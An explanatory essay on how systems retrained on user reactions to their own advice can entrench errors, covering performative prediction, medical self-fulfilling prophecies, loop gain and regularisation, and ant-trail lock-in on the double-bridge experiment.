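# How Systems That Learn from User Behaviour Entrench Their Own Mistakes, and What Breaks the Loop

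## The loop from advice to behaviour to training data

Many computer systems that advise people also learn from what those people do next. A film or restaurant recommender ranks the options and stores the clicks and visits that follow. A credit score guides a lender's decisions, and the repayments of the people who got loans go into the next score. Engineers build such systems with machine learning, which means they fit a statistical model to past examples and use it to make predictions about new cases.

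Models go out of date, so their makers retrain them on newer data. Some of that data consists of people's reactions to the previous version, so the system's output affects its later input, creating a feedback loop. Predictions that change what they predict are called "performative." Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, counts election polls, credit scores, traffic estimates and chatbots among them.

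Learning from users often improves a system, since users know things the engineers don't. But if a system gives wrong advice and enough people follow it, the next version learns from a record in which that advice looks right.

### Once round, with two roads

Suppose a navigation app can recommend two routes from a suburb to the city centre: route A, which takes 25 minutes, and route B, which takes 20. The app recommends A because of an early fault in its map data. Its engineers assume that drivers know which route is better, so they count trips instead of timing the routes, and each new version recommends the route with more trips in the past week.

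The loop has four steps. First, the app produces an output, here the advice to take A. Second, some drivers follow the advice; the follow rate is the share of cases in which people do so. Third, every trip leaves a trace, a recorded piece of behaviour that later serves as training data. A click, an arrest or an accepted suggestion can be a trace too. The fourth step is retraining, in which the engineers fit the model again on data collected while its previous version was in use. The new version then produces the next output.

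With a thousand drivers each week and a follow rate of 80 per cent, 800 take A because the app recommended it. Even if the other 200 know the area and all choose B, the app logs 800 trips on A and 200 on B, so its next version recommends A again. The 200 cannot change this, because any follow rate above one half gives the recommended route a majority whatever the other drivers choose. The app is in lock-in, a state that persists through further retraining on the system's own traces although a better state exists.

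In practice, how often drivers follow a recommended route varies with the driver and the occasion. Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, recorded the trips of 17 drivers, mostly in the Philippines and Japan, and interviewed them. The drivers took the recommended route when they were in a hurry, but otherwise many kept to roads they knew, and some left the route when the app sent them down a road that looked unsuitable. The study shows that drivers don't follow recommendations automatically, but its sample is too small to estimate how often they do follow them.

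Like the toy app with two roads, real navigation services learn from trips that their own advice guided. According to Google's *How navigation data makes Maps better for everyone*, the company collects details such as the route a user took and uses them to improve navigation. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a model that infers drivers' preferences from their trips. Its training set held 110 million routes, all recorded while the drivers had navigation switched on, and a predicted route counted as correct only if it matched the driven one exactly. The model is much less crude than a trip counter, since it also uses predicted travel times and the properties of each road. In at least one case, the trips corrected a mistake. The map listed a road in Nottingham as private property because of a gate that never closes, so the road carried a heavy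 penalty. The model learned from the trips to cancel the penalty, presumably because enough drivers had been using the road anyway. The four steps therefore occur in a real service, and drivers who ignore the advice can correct it, but none of this shows that Google Maps is stuck on bad routes.

The loop can also repeat within hours. The company Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI models, one of which suggests the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, reports that this model handles over 400 million requests a day and describes training it on which suggestions users accept and reject. Another Cursor model, Composer, carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor trains it using users' responses and releases a new version as often as every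 five hours.

### Termites, ants and stigmergy

Biologists call this kind of loop stigmergy. *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (Theraulaz and Bonabeau, 1999) traces the idea to the French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé, who proposed it in 1959 from work on termites rebuilding their nests. He wanted to explain what had puzzled biologists in the first half of the century, which was how insects that each seemed to work alone could build a nest that looked coordinated. A particular arrangement of building material prompts a termite to add to it. The addition changes the arrangement, which prompts the next act, by the same termite or another, so the termites can build without a plan or a leader.

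Grassé called this stigmergy, from the Greek *stigma* (a sting or goad) and *ergon* (work). He wrote, in the English translation printed in Stigmergic Systems' *Introduction to stigmergy*, "The worker does not direct his work, but is guided by it." The term is now used well beyond insects. *Stigmergy as a Universal Coordination Mechanism I* (Heylighen, 2016) defines it as a form of coordination in which work leaves a trace in the environment that stimulates further work.

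Such marks guide the next worker whether or not they are right. Theraulaz and Bonabeau describe a 1978 study by Smith of a solitary wasp that builds a curved mud funnel over its nest entrance. Smith made a round hole in the neck of a half-built funnel. The hole resembled the bare nest entrance, which is the wasp's cue to start building. The wasp examined the damage several times, then built a second funnel on top of the first.

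An ant trail is the closest analogy to the navigation app. An ant that has found food marks the ground with scent on its way home, other ants follow the scent, and those that reach the food add their own. The trail corresponds to the stored traces (the trip counts in the example), the ant to the driver, and the food to the driver's goal of arriving sooner. Both work by reinforcement, meaning that each use of an option makes its next use more likely, so a colony can also get stuck on the worse of two paths.

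Two differences matter for remedies. An ant smells the trail itself, whereas a driver sees only the advice a model derives from past trips, and the model can turn a narrow majority of those trips into the same advice for everyone. Scent also evaporates on its own, while a database row keeps its full weight until somebody reduces it or deletes the row. The weakening of old traces over time is called decay, and its rate per step is written ρ.

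### Two ways an error survives

The trip-counting app's engineers wanted to learn which road drivers prefer, but their data mostly copied the app's own recommendation. This is a distorted record, in which following the prediction pulls the recorded outcome toward it. The effect is harsher in lending. A bank's model rates an applicant as a likely defaulter, the bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher rate makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example, in which a forecast that a patient will die leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment.

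How bad the distortion gets depends on how much of the recorded outcome is unaffected by the model's prediction. Hardt calls this part the stable signal. In Hardt's example, a video platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays those with high predictions more prominently, which raises their watch time. The stable signal there is the quality of the video. In the trip counts, it is the choices of the two hundred independent drivers, who are outnumbered by the eight hundred followers. The loop gain, β, is the fraction of an error in one version of the model that reappears in the next through the data. If β is 0.5, an estimate that is ten minutes off will be five minutes off after one retraining, and if β is 1, it will still be ten minutes off.

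Advice can also push outcomes away from the forecast. If everyone takes the recommended road, it may jam, making the forecast of a quick trip wrong. An error then comes back with its sign reversed, and β is negative. The example with routes A and B leaves out congestion.

Now suppose the engineers see their mistake and record trip times instead of trip counts. Every trip on A is recorded as 25 minutes, but the app still estimates 30 minutes for B because of the same early fault. If every driver follows the advice, nobody drives B, so that estimate is never checked. The app keeps recommending the slower road even though every entry in its database is correct. The problem is a missing record, which comes from a lack of exposure. Exposure is whether an option was shown or tried at all, and so could leave a trace. An option's propensity is the probability that the system would show or choose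 it, which is zero for B. The exploration rate, written ε, is the share of choices made without regard to the traces. If ε were 2 per cent, the app would send 20 of its thousand drivers down a road picked at random, and about ten of them would find that B takes 20 minutes.

Ten trips are more than enough for the app with the stopwatch, but two hundred a week on B were not enough for the app that counts trips. The stopwatch corrects distorted records but does not supply missing ones. Whether a remedy works therefore depends first on which of these two problems a system has, and some systems have both.

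The distinction has a counterpart in the literature. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted the loops in them by the part of the process that a decision changes:

- In an outcome loop the decision changes the result before anyone records it, as with the bank's interest rate. This is the distorted record.
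- In an ML (machine learning) model loop the decision settles which cases enter the training data at all. An employer learns about the skills of the people it hired, and the police register crime where they patrol. This is the missing record.
- In a sampling loop the decision changes who turns up next time. People whose accent a voice assistant handles badly stop using it, and their speech disappears from its data.
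- In an individual loop the decision changes the person, for example when a reader's opinions shift toward the articles that a news site recommends.
- In a feature loop the decision changes what the system measures about the person, such as a credit score, while the person stays the same.

Pagan and colleagues also simulated each type of loop on a small recommender with one item and two groups of users. For the outcome loop, they assumed that a recommendation raised the chance of a click by 20 per cent and that its absence lowered the chance by as much. The model started out unbiased but came to overstate one group's interest by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and understate the other's by the same amount, and these errors persisted. For the ML model loop, they let the system see responses only from users who had received the recommendation. Its error lasted much longer for the less interested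 group than for the other, but eventually shrank toward zero because noise in the data occasionally led the system to recommend the item to members of that group, which amounted to accidental exploration. In the feature loop, new clicks gradually removed an initial bias, so loops aren't inherently harmful.

*Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation, which gives an idea of how much harm a missing record can do. The researchers took the real daily schedules of several thousand residents in each of four American metropolitan areas and let a recommender choose where they ate. Every week for about three years, they retrained it on the previous four months of visits. A restaurant with no visits in those months dropped out of the recommendations. By the end, between 21 and 71 per cent of the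 restaurants had no simulated visitors, depending on the city and the algorithm. In a control run, where the researchers trained each algorithm only once, the range was 5 to 30 per cent. By that comparison, retraining accounts for 55 to 75 per cent of the loss. The main runs assume that people always follow the recommendations, which real diners would not do, so the difference between the two runs is more informative than the totals.

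### Two neighbouring problems

Models also go wrong because the world changes for reasons unrelated to their use. A new bridge makes route B shorter, or a hospital's patients get older. Fybish and Susnjak call such shifts exogenous, and those caused by a model's own use endogenous. The two can look alike in the data, but they need different treatment. After the bridge opens, last year's trips describe a road network that no longer exists, and the engineers should drop them. In a feedback loop, the oldest trips may be the most valuable, because drivers made them before the app gave any advice. Those trips are independent data, meaning observations whose content the system's earlier outputs did not influence. A surveyor who times both roads on a schedule set without reference to the app also collects independent data.

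The other related case is training a model on its own raw output. A language model that learns from text written by an earlier model can lose the rarer parts of what the earlier one produced, a decline known as "model collapse". Hardt notes that adding real data can stop it. In that case output becomes training data without anyone acting on it, whereas in the loop from advice to behaviour a person has to take the route or accept the line of code, and can refuse. This difference shrinks as the follow rate approaches 100 per cent, because people who always follow the system's suggestions add nothing of their own.

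To correct an entrenched error, engineers can let old traces decay, send some users down untried roads, or estimate the system's own influence and subtract it. They can also make each trace depend on how the trip turned out, or pay for independent data. We need to know which of these methods break the lock-in, and under what conditions. Forgetting is the easiest to implement, but the trip-counting app already forgets everything older than a week and still recommends A.

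## When following a prediction makes the record agree with it

The loop gain β largely determines whether an error fades or grows over successive versions. The mathematics is fairly simple and gives a more hopeful answer than the trip-counting app would suggest, but the medical studies are less encouraging.

### Stable and optimal models

Ordinary machine learning assumes that examples come from a fixed source and looks for the model with the smallest average error on them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) lets the source depend on the model. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that results from using it.

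Retraining may arrive at a model that is already the best fit to the data it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable, because further retraining returns the same model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data it produces. Engineers can test for stability by comparing the current model with alternatives on the data that the current model produced. To test for optimality, they would have to score each alternative on the data it would have produced, which they don't have.

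Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose, for example, that the coin would land heads 60 per cent of the time if nobody made a forecast, and that each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50 raises the chance of heads by a quarter of a point (β = 0.25). A forecast of 63.3 per cent is stable, because the coin then lands heads 63.3 per cent of the time. Yet a forecast of 70 per cent has a slightly lower average squared error (0.230 against 0.232), although the coin then lands heads only 65 per cent of the time. The higher forecast moves the coin further from an even chance, which makes it easier to predict, and this reduces the error by more than the overstatement adds.

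"Optimal" therefore means only that the predictions have the smallest error. If heads stands for a loan default, the optimal forecast causes more defaults than the stable one, and both cause more than no forecast would.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. For a single number fitted by squared error, the condition is that β lies between −1 and 1. They also proved, under similar conditions, that a stable model is close to an optimal one when the response is weak. Neither result shows that the stable model is good for the people it affects. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape outcomes yet make forecasts that no efficient test can tell apart from those outcomes, and questions whether such predictors have any real value.

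### How much of an error comes back

The 2020 results cover weak influence. Hardt, who co-wrote that paper, has since worked out what happens when the influence is strong. In Hardt's model, the average outcome in the record has two parts:

recorded average = α × stable signal + β × prediction

Here α is the strength of the stable signal. In the video platform example, suppose a video's quality accounts for 2 minutes of watch time, and each minute of predicted watch time gives the video enough extra prominence to add 0.8 minutes. A model fitted by squared error predicts the average recorded watch time, so each new prediction equals 2 plus 0.8 times the old one. The predictions settle at 10 minutes, because 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 10.

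Now suppose the current version predicts 20 minutes, which is 10 more than the level at which retraining settles. The next three versions predict 18, 16.4 and 15.1, so the error, measured from that level, falls from 10 to 8, 6.4 and then 5.1. About half of it remains after three rounds. The level at which retraining settles is five times what the video's quality contributes.

If β is 1.2, the error grows by a fifth each round and the predictions never settle. Hardt's remedy is a penalty on large predictions. Engineers call this regularisation and normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise. Instead of minimising the squared error alone, the model minimises

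(prediction − outcome)² + δ × prediction²

where δ sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best prediction is the recorded average divided by 1 + δ. Each retraining therefore gives

next prediction = (α × stable signal + β × current prediction) / (1 + δ)

This settles at α × stable signal / (1 + δ − β). Subtracting that level from both sides shows that each error is β/(1 + δ) times the previous one. With β = 1.2 and δ = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2/1.5, or 0.8 again. For positive feedback, the error shrinks whenever δ is above β − 1.

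Each video settles at the same multiple of its stable signal, so the videos end up in order of quality even if they started in the wrong order. The table follows two videos whose quality accounts for 2 minutes and 1 minute. The first version wrongly predicts 5 minutes for the better video and 20 for the worse one.

| Feedback and penalty | First version (better, worse) | After 3 retrainings | After 8 retrainings | Settles at |
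|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.8, no penalty | 5 and 20 | 7.4 and 12.7 | 9.2 and 7.5 | 10 and 5 |
| β = 1.2, no penalty | 5 and 20 | 15.9 and 38.2 | 54.5 and 102.5 | never |
| β = 1.2, δ = 0.5 | 5 and 20 | 5.8 and 11.9 | 6.4 and 6.1 | 6.7 and 3.3 |

The better video overtakes the worse one within eight rounds in the first and last rows, but never in the middle row. However, the penalty makes the model predict the wrong amounts. In the last row, it ends up predicting 6.7 minutes for a video that people watch for 10. Hardt states that retraining preserves the ranking of the alternatives but not the absolute numbers. The ranking is enough for a platform that only needs to decide which video comes first, but a bank that sets interest rates by the predicted chance of default needs accurate numbers. Engineers can correct the numbers if they know β, which they can estimate from successive versions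 of the model.

When only the order matters, engineers can rescale all the predictions together after each retraining to keep their overall size fixed, instead of using the penalty. Hardt proves that this recovers the right order for any positive β, unless the first version was the exact opposite of the stable signal.

In one of Hardt's examples, a click depends 90 per cent on where the model displayed an item and 10 per cent on the item's quality. Repeated retraining still ends up ranking items by quality, but slowly. With those weights, an error takes seven rounds to halve and 22 to fall below a tenth of its original size. For a company that retrains monthly, 22 rounds take nearly two years. A company that retrains every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, would need less than five days, provided that each round brought in enough data.

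### What the result assumes

Above all, every option has to keep appearing in the data. In Hardt's model, the platform can show one video a million times and another a hundred times without harm, because each video's average watch time depends only on the viewings it did get. If the platform stops showing a video altogether, there is no average to learn from, and no penalty can supply one. The restaurants that dropped out of the simulated recommendations in Weng and colleagues' study had this problem. Hardt's results on full retraining also assume unlimited data, so that the averages are exact. In practice a hundred viewings give only a rough average, so the problem is nearly as bad for an option that has almost disappeared from the data.

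The ranking also depends on the feedback being equally strong for every option. Suppose the better video, at 2 minutes, has a β of 0.5, while the worse one, at 1 minute, has a β of 0.8 because it suits the home page. Without a penalty, they settle at 4 and 5 minutes, and the wrong order is permanent. Hardt gives the formula for this case and notes that the result need not align with the stable signal. A penalty can help here too. With δ = 0.5, the formula gives 2 minutes for the better video and 1.4 for the worse one.

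The trip-counting app's bad recommendation persists because the app recommends the winning road to everyone, whether that road won by one trip or by six hundred. With the same follow rate of 80 per cent, β would be 0.8 and the recommendation would fade if the app recommended A only to the share of drivers who took A the week before. If everyone were advised to take A in the first week, 80 per cent would do so, followed by 64, 51 and 41 per cent in the next three weeks. By the fourth week, most drivers would be on the faster road. Drivers would be no more independent than before, but the app would now respond to the size of the majority. Hardt extends the result to several curved responses, but not to a jump from one recommendation to the other.

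Hardt's recursion also describes only a single model learning from its own effects, whereas in many markets several models learn from each other's effects. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, put all these influences into one matrix and show that joint retraining converges if the matrix's largest amplification factor is below one. Above one, convergence is not guaranteed in general. For example, suppose two lenders' models each have an effect of 0.3 on their own next version and 0.8 on the other's. Each would converge if retrained alone, but together their factor is 1.1.

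Finally, a stable signal can still be misleading. If a hospital has always given one group of patients worse care, that group's higher death rate will be stable, and a retrained model will learn it.

### False alarms that become deaths

If doctors in an intensive care unit withdraw treatment because a model wrongly predicted death, and the patient dies, the hospital's records will show the prediction as correct. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated retraining a model on such records. They used 31,269 intensive-care stays from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, about a tenth of which ended in death. They trained a model to predict deaths, then gave it new patients in batches. For each false alarm, they changed the patient's recorded outcome from survival to death with a probability that represented the clinicians'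 trust in the model. When the model wrongly predicted survival, they left the record unchanged, reasoning that a patient who would die even with treatment would die whatever the model predicted. After each batch they retrained the model and reset its alarm threshold, aiming to keep false alarms at 20 per cent of survivors. They set the threshold using the corrupted records, as a real hospital would have to.

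With full trust, the false alarm rate among untouched test patients rose with each update. The usual measure of quality, the AUC, did not reveal this. The AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives. For logistic regression, a simple linear model, it stayed level while the false alarm rate rose.

This looks very much like Hardt's result from the opposite direction. The ranking of patients by risk stayed accurate, but the predictions became unreliable about the absolute level of risk, which doctors depend on when they act on an alarm.

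The ranking didn't always hold up either. Adam and colleagues also tested a random forest, which averages many decision trees. When they retrained it every year on clean records, it did much better than a model trained on the first two years and never updated, but when they retrained it on records that its own false alarms had altered, it did worse than that model. False alarms rose among the fastest when a model was refitted on the past year alone. They rose more slowly when it was refitted on all the data, including records from before it was in use, and when clinicians trusted it less.

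The same group extended this work in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), adding data on incomes and credit risk and testing neural networks of different sizes. The group assumed almost throughout that every false alarm becomes a false record. When the initial false alarm rate was 20 per cent, a network with four hidden layers deteriorated much faster than logistic regression, because a flexible model is better at memorising false records. At 10 per cent there was no clear difference. Weight decay, a penalty on large coefficients that is closely related to Hardt's δ, slowed the deterioration substantially. Frequent updates did extra harm when the engineers discarded old data on a rolling basis, but not when they kept all of it.

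Adam and colleagues tried three methods of finding the false records afterwards, but on the credit data none did better than chance. On the hospital data, the crudest remedy worked best. It discards every new case in which the model raised an alarm, so it loses the correct alarms along with the false ones. A hospital wouldn't catch the problem in the usual silent trial either, in which clinicians don't see the model's predictions, because those predictions can't change outcomes.

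### Accurate and harmful

A prediction can do this kind of damage without any retraining. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and treats only the patients with good prospects. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, so patients who have them don't get radiotherapy. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it would help most.

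An example with invented figures shows why nobody notices the harm. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and that with radiotherapy 70 per cent of patients with slow tumours and 50 per cent of those with fast ones survive six months. Without it, only 30 per cent of the fast group do. Once the hospital follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from the fast group, the gap in survival widens from 20 points to 40, and the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The model looks better because more patients with fast tumours die. Retraining would lower the fast group's predicted survival from 50 per cent to 30 but leave the treatment rule unchanged, so the model would then be stable in Perdomo and colleagues' terms.

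In numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1 after deployment, without assuming extreme treatment effects. They also examined calibration, which means that among patients with a predicted risk of 30 per cent, 30 per cent have the outcome. They proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either it changed nobody's treatment or the treatment made no difference. A useful model that was calibrated before deployment should therefore be miscalibrated afterwards. The proofs cover a simple setting, with one yes-or-no fact about each patient and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They show that accurate, harmful models exist under ordinary conditions, but not how common they are. To evaluate a particular model, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives it to randomly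 chosen caregivers and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) adds the retraining step in an illustration about ECMO, a scarce and risky therapy in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. A model gives a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9 per cent chance of survival. The hospital's cutoff is 10 per cent, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies, as do similar patients. After recalibration, the model puts the chance at zero. If ECMO has improved in the meantime, the hospital won't find out, because following the model's predictions has left it with no recent records of such patients receiving it.

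Some of these patients would have died even with treatment, so for them the forecast was correct. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* argues that these cases are a problem too. It distinguishes prophecies that change the outcome from those that change only how the outcome came about, and argues that both prevent doctors from learning. The record shows the same death in both cases, so nobody can tell which forecasts would have been correct if the patients had been treated.

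*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* proposes giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. It also points out that large data sets may contain patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. Those patients' records are the most informative for checking the forecasts, but they are rare when doctors usually follow the forecasts.

### Whether the prediction adds to the outcome or replaces it

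Hardt concludes that retraining finds the stable signal even when that signal is weak, while Adam and colleagues conclude that a model can end up predicting its own output. Both are right about the systems they describe, but they make different assumptions about how a prediction affects the outcome.

In Hardt's model, the prediction adds to the outcome. At any level of prominence, people watch a dull video for less time than a good one, so a video's quality affects every record. In the simulations with full trust, the prediction replaces the outcome, and the record lists a patient as dead after an alarm whether or not treatment would have saved them. The records of patients with alarms therefore no longer contain the stable signal that Hardt's theorem requires.

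Real hospitals are somewhere in between, and there the cutoff matters. Suppose 10 per cent of a group of patients die under treatment, in a hospital where the alarm sounds at a predicted risk of 30 per cent. A faulty first version raises the alarm for all of them. If the alarm leads to the deaths of half of those who would have survived, recorded mortality in the group is 55 per cent, and the next version raises the alarm again. If it leads to the deaths of one in five, recorded mortality is 28 per cent, and the next version drops the alarm. In the first case the error persists despite a stable signal, much as it did with the two hundred independent drivers.

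So Hardt's optimism seems justified for systems that nudge, such as a feed that shows an item somewhat more or less prominently. It is much less safe when a prediction that crosses a threshold triggers drastic action. Adam and colleagues fairly call their 2020 study a worst-case analysis, since doctors rarely follow a model blindly. But discovering a model's error through a death rate of 28 per cent instead of 10 would do terrible harm.

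### Predictions that defeat themselves

When drivers jam the road the app recommended, β is negative. With a β of −0.8, an estimate that is 10 minutes too high becomes 8 minutes too low and then 6.4 minutes too high, and the swings die out. With a β of −1.2, the swings grow unless a penalty makes each error smaller than the last.

If everyone reacts at once, there may be no stable forecast. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. With repeated retraining, the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The same happens with a road that is empty whenever the app predicts a jam and jammed whenever it doesn't.

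In medicine, a warning is usually meant to prevent the event it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that warns of a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. The doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the blood pressure holds, and the warning then looks like a false alarm in the data. Retraining on such data teaches the model to stop warning about the patients whom the warnings save. In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) find that updating a risk score that already drives interventions leads to miscalibrated predictions. A hospital may withdraw a good model because its AUC has fallen, a mistake that van Amsterdam and colleagues also warn against.

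Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, estimated the size of the effect for CHARTwatch, a model in daily use at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. Since October 2020, it has predicted which patients on the medical wards will deteriorate. The researchers surveyed clinicians and reviewed charts for 100 consecutive alerts, and the clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts. They then simulated retraining under different assumptions about how often an alert saves a patient, and 10 per cent came closest to what they had observed. At that rate, a single retraining changed the AUC by less than 2 per cent, although the changes added up over repeated rounds. This effect is much weaker than the one in the full-trust simulations. It also works in the opposite direction, with alerts preventing bad outcomes, so the study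 can't be used to estimate how often a false alarm causes one.

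## How ants become trapped on their own trails

Ant colonies get stuck just as the trip-counting app does, even though no ant gives advice and each one picks its own way at every fork. Biologists can study this more closely than anyone can study a navigation service, because they build the ants' paths and can open a better one at any time.

### The double bridge

In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) put a bridge between laboratory colonies of the Argentine ant (*Linepithema humile*) and their food. The bridge had two sections, each split into a short and a long branch that rejoined. The sections were mirror images, and both branches left the fork at the same angle, so a habit of turning left could not decide the outcome. Within four to eight minutes, the ants clearly preferred one branch. The table gives the results as reported by Manoj and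 Prasath (2026) in *Emergent stigmergy and pheromone-guided decisions in a foraging collective*.

| Length of the long branch relative to the short one | When the short branch opened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal branches) | At the start | One branch won 12 of 26 trials, the other 14 |
| 1.4 | At the start | The short branch won 15 of 18 trials |
| 2 | At the start | The short branch won 14 of 14 trials |
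| 2 | After 30 minutes | 2 of 18 colonies switched to the short branch |

When the branches were equal, each colony settled firmly on one of them, but chance determined which. Jean-Louis Deneubourg's group found the same in a 1990 experiment. The ants in that experiment used both branches about equally at first and ended up on one, according to Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*.

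When one branch was half as long as the other and both were open from the start, the colonies always chose the short one, which carried more than 80 per cent of the traffic in 11 of the 14 trials. No ant needs to compare the two lengths. Argentine ants (formerly *Iridomyrmex humilis*) leave scent in both directions, although Aron and Pasteels (1989), in *Spatial Organisation in the Argentine Ant Iridomyrmex humilis Mayr*, found that returning ants lay longer and more frequent marks. In Goss and colleagues' model, an ant on the short branch reaches the far fork after 20 seconds and one on the long branch after 40. For the 20 seconds in between, ants coming the other way find scent only on the short branch, so more of them take it and add their own marks.

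In the last experiment this advantage came too late, because the colonies had been marking the long branch for half an hour before the researchers opened the short one. Twenty to thirty minutes later, 16 of the 18 colonies were still walking twice as far as they needed to.

### How a small lead grows

Deneubourg's choice function gives the probability that an ant at a fork takes branch A:

probability of A = (k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ]

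Here A and B are the amounts of scent on the two branches, counted in ant crossings. The constant k is the attraction of a branch without scent. The larger it is, the more ants have to cross before the scent affects their choice much. The exponent n determines how strongly ants react to a difference in scent. If k is negligible, a branch with twice the scent of the other gets twice as many ants when n is 1 and four times as many when n is 2. For Argentine ants, Goss and colleagues used k = 20 and n = 2.

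Suppose that, by chance, 55 of the first 100 ants take A and 45 take B. The next ant then takes A with a probability of 75² / (75² + 65²), or 57 per cent, which is slightly more than A's share so far. If later ants divide exactly as the formula predicts, A has 64 per cent of all crossings after 500 ants and 73 per cent after 1,000. By then, 86 per cent of new arrivals choose A.

Near an even split, the formula makes a branch's lead grow only when total crossings exceed 2k/(n − 1), which is 40 with these values. Below that, the constant k pulls the split back toward one half. With n = 1, a lead never grows, and the 55 to 45 lead would slowly shrink to about 54 to 46. This fits the finding that colonies chose more reliably when traffic was heavier. Traffic in the trials ranged from 317 to 1,043 ants in ten minutes, so most colonies would have passed 40 crossings within about a minute. The trip-counting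 app corresponds to an extremely large n, since even the smallest lead decides the advice for everyone.

The same formula explains the late shortcut. Suppose 1,000 ants have marked the long branch when the short one opens. The next ant takes the short branch with probability 20² / (20² + 1,020²), or about one in 2,600. Every ant that takes the long branch makes it more attractive. If no scent evaporates, the probabilities for all later ants add up to only about 0.4, however many ants follow, so there is a good chance that no ant will ever try the shortcut. With n = 1, the next ant would try it with probability one in 52, and the sum would grow without limit, so ants would keep trying it from time to time.

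Goss and colleagues left evaporation out of their formula because the scent lasts about as long as the experiment or longer. As Manoj and Prasath point out, a trap in a model without evaporation is permanent by construction. This is a weakness, because the experiment shows only that most colonies had not switched within half an hour.

### What a single ant does

The numbers k and n describe colonies. Von Thienen, Metzler and Witte (2015) object in *Modeling shortest path selection of the ant Linepithema humile using psychophysical theory* that nobody had measured them in individual ants, and that modellers had instead adjusted them until the formula matched the bridge results. For another species, the black garden ant (*Lasius niger*), *The Trail Less Traveled* cites an estimate of k = 6 and n = 2, but warns that such estimates may partly reflect the experimental conditions.

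Perna and colleagues watched individual ants instead. They let twelve groups of 1,000 Argentine ants explore an empty arena one metre across and recorded about 600,000 short movements. They couldn't measure the scent directly, so they used the number of earlier ants that had crossed a spot as a substitute. An ant's turn depended on the difference in scent between its left and right sides, divided by the total:

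turning angle ∝ (left − right) / (left + right)

Ten marks against five therefore produce the same turn as a hundred against fifty. This proportional response is roughly equivalent to n = 1, which by the arithmetic above should not make a colony commit to one branch. Yet when Perna and colleagues simulated ants with this rule on a bridge, about 70 per cent ended up on the same branch.

An ant makes several small turns on its way to the fork, each biased toward the stronger scent, and random errors scatter its course around the direction it aims for. If the aim shifts slightly to the left, a large part of the bell curve of possible arrival points moves left of the dividing point. The share of ants going left therefore responds more steeply to a difference in scent than any single turn does. Von Thienen and colleagues also used measured responses to reproduce the ants' choice of the shorter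 path, after replacing Deneubourg's function with a curve from the psychology of perception.

So a system can lock in even though each of its parts reacts mildly. A recommender may score items in strict proportion to their clicks and still get stuck, because the screen has room for only ten items. To judge the risk, engineers need to know how strongly the whole loop responds, including the step that turns a gradual score into a yes-or-no choice.

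### A trail as the solution to a planning problem

Most models of ant trails assume that ants lay and follow scent, and that the scent evaporates. Manoj and Prasath, of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, derive these rules from a problem that doesn't mention scent. They use optimal control, the branch of mathematics that looks for the actions with the lowest total cost over time. In their model, moving has a cost for an outbound ant. The ant gains a small reward for being where other ants are returning from the food, and a larger one for reaching the food. Rewards and costs count for less the further they are in the future, at a discount rate λ.

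The solution assigns a value to every place, namely the lowest expected cost of continuing from there. Manoj and Prasath then rewrite this value as minus a constant times the logarithm of a new quantity, Z. The equation for Z turns out to describe something very like scent:

change in Z = spreading + deposits by returning ants − losses

An ant does best by moving toward higher Z, and the discount rate λ sets the speed of the losses, because a reward t minutes in the future is worth a fraction e^(−λt) of its full value. If scent evaporates at the rate λ, the same fraction of a mark remains after t minutes.

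To compute the value exactly, an ant would have to know where other ants will be later, but scent depends on where they have already been. Manoj and Prasath therefore run the equation forward in time, so that the trail adds up past traffic. This version and the exact one lead to the same trail as long as conditions stay the same. After a change, such as the opening of a shortcut, the colony lags behind by about one scent lifetime.

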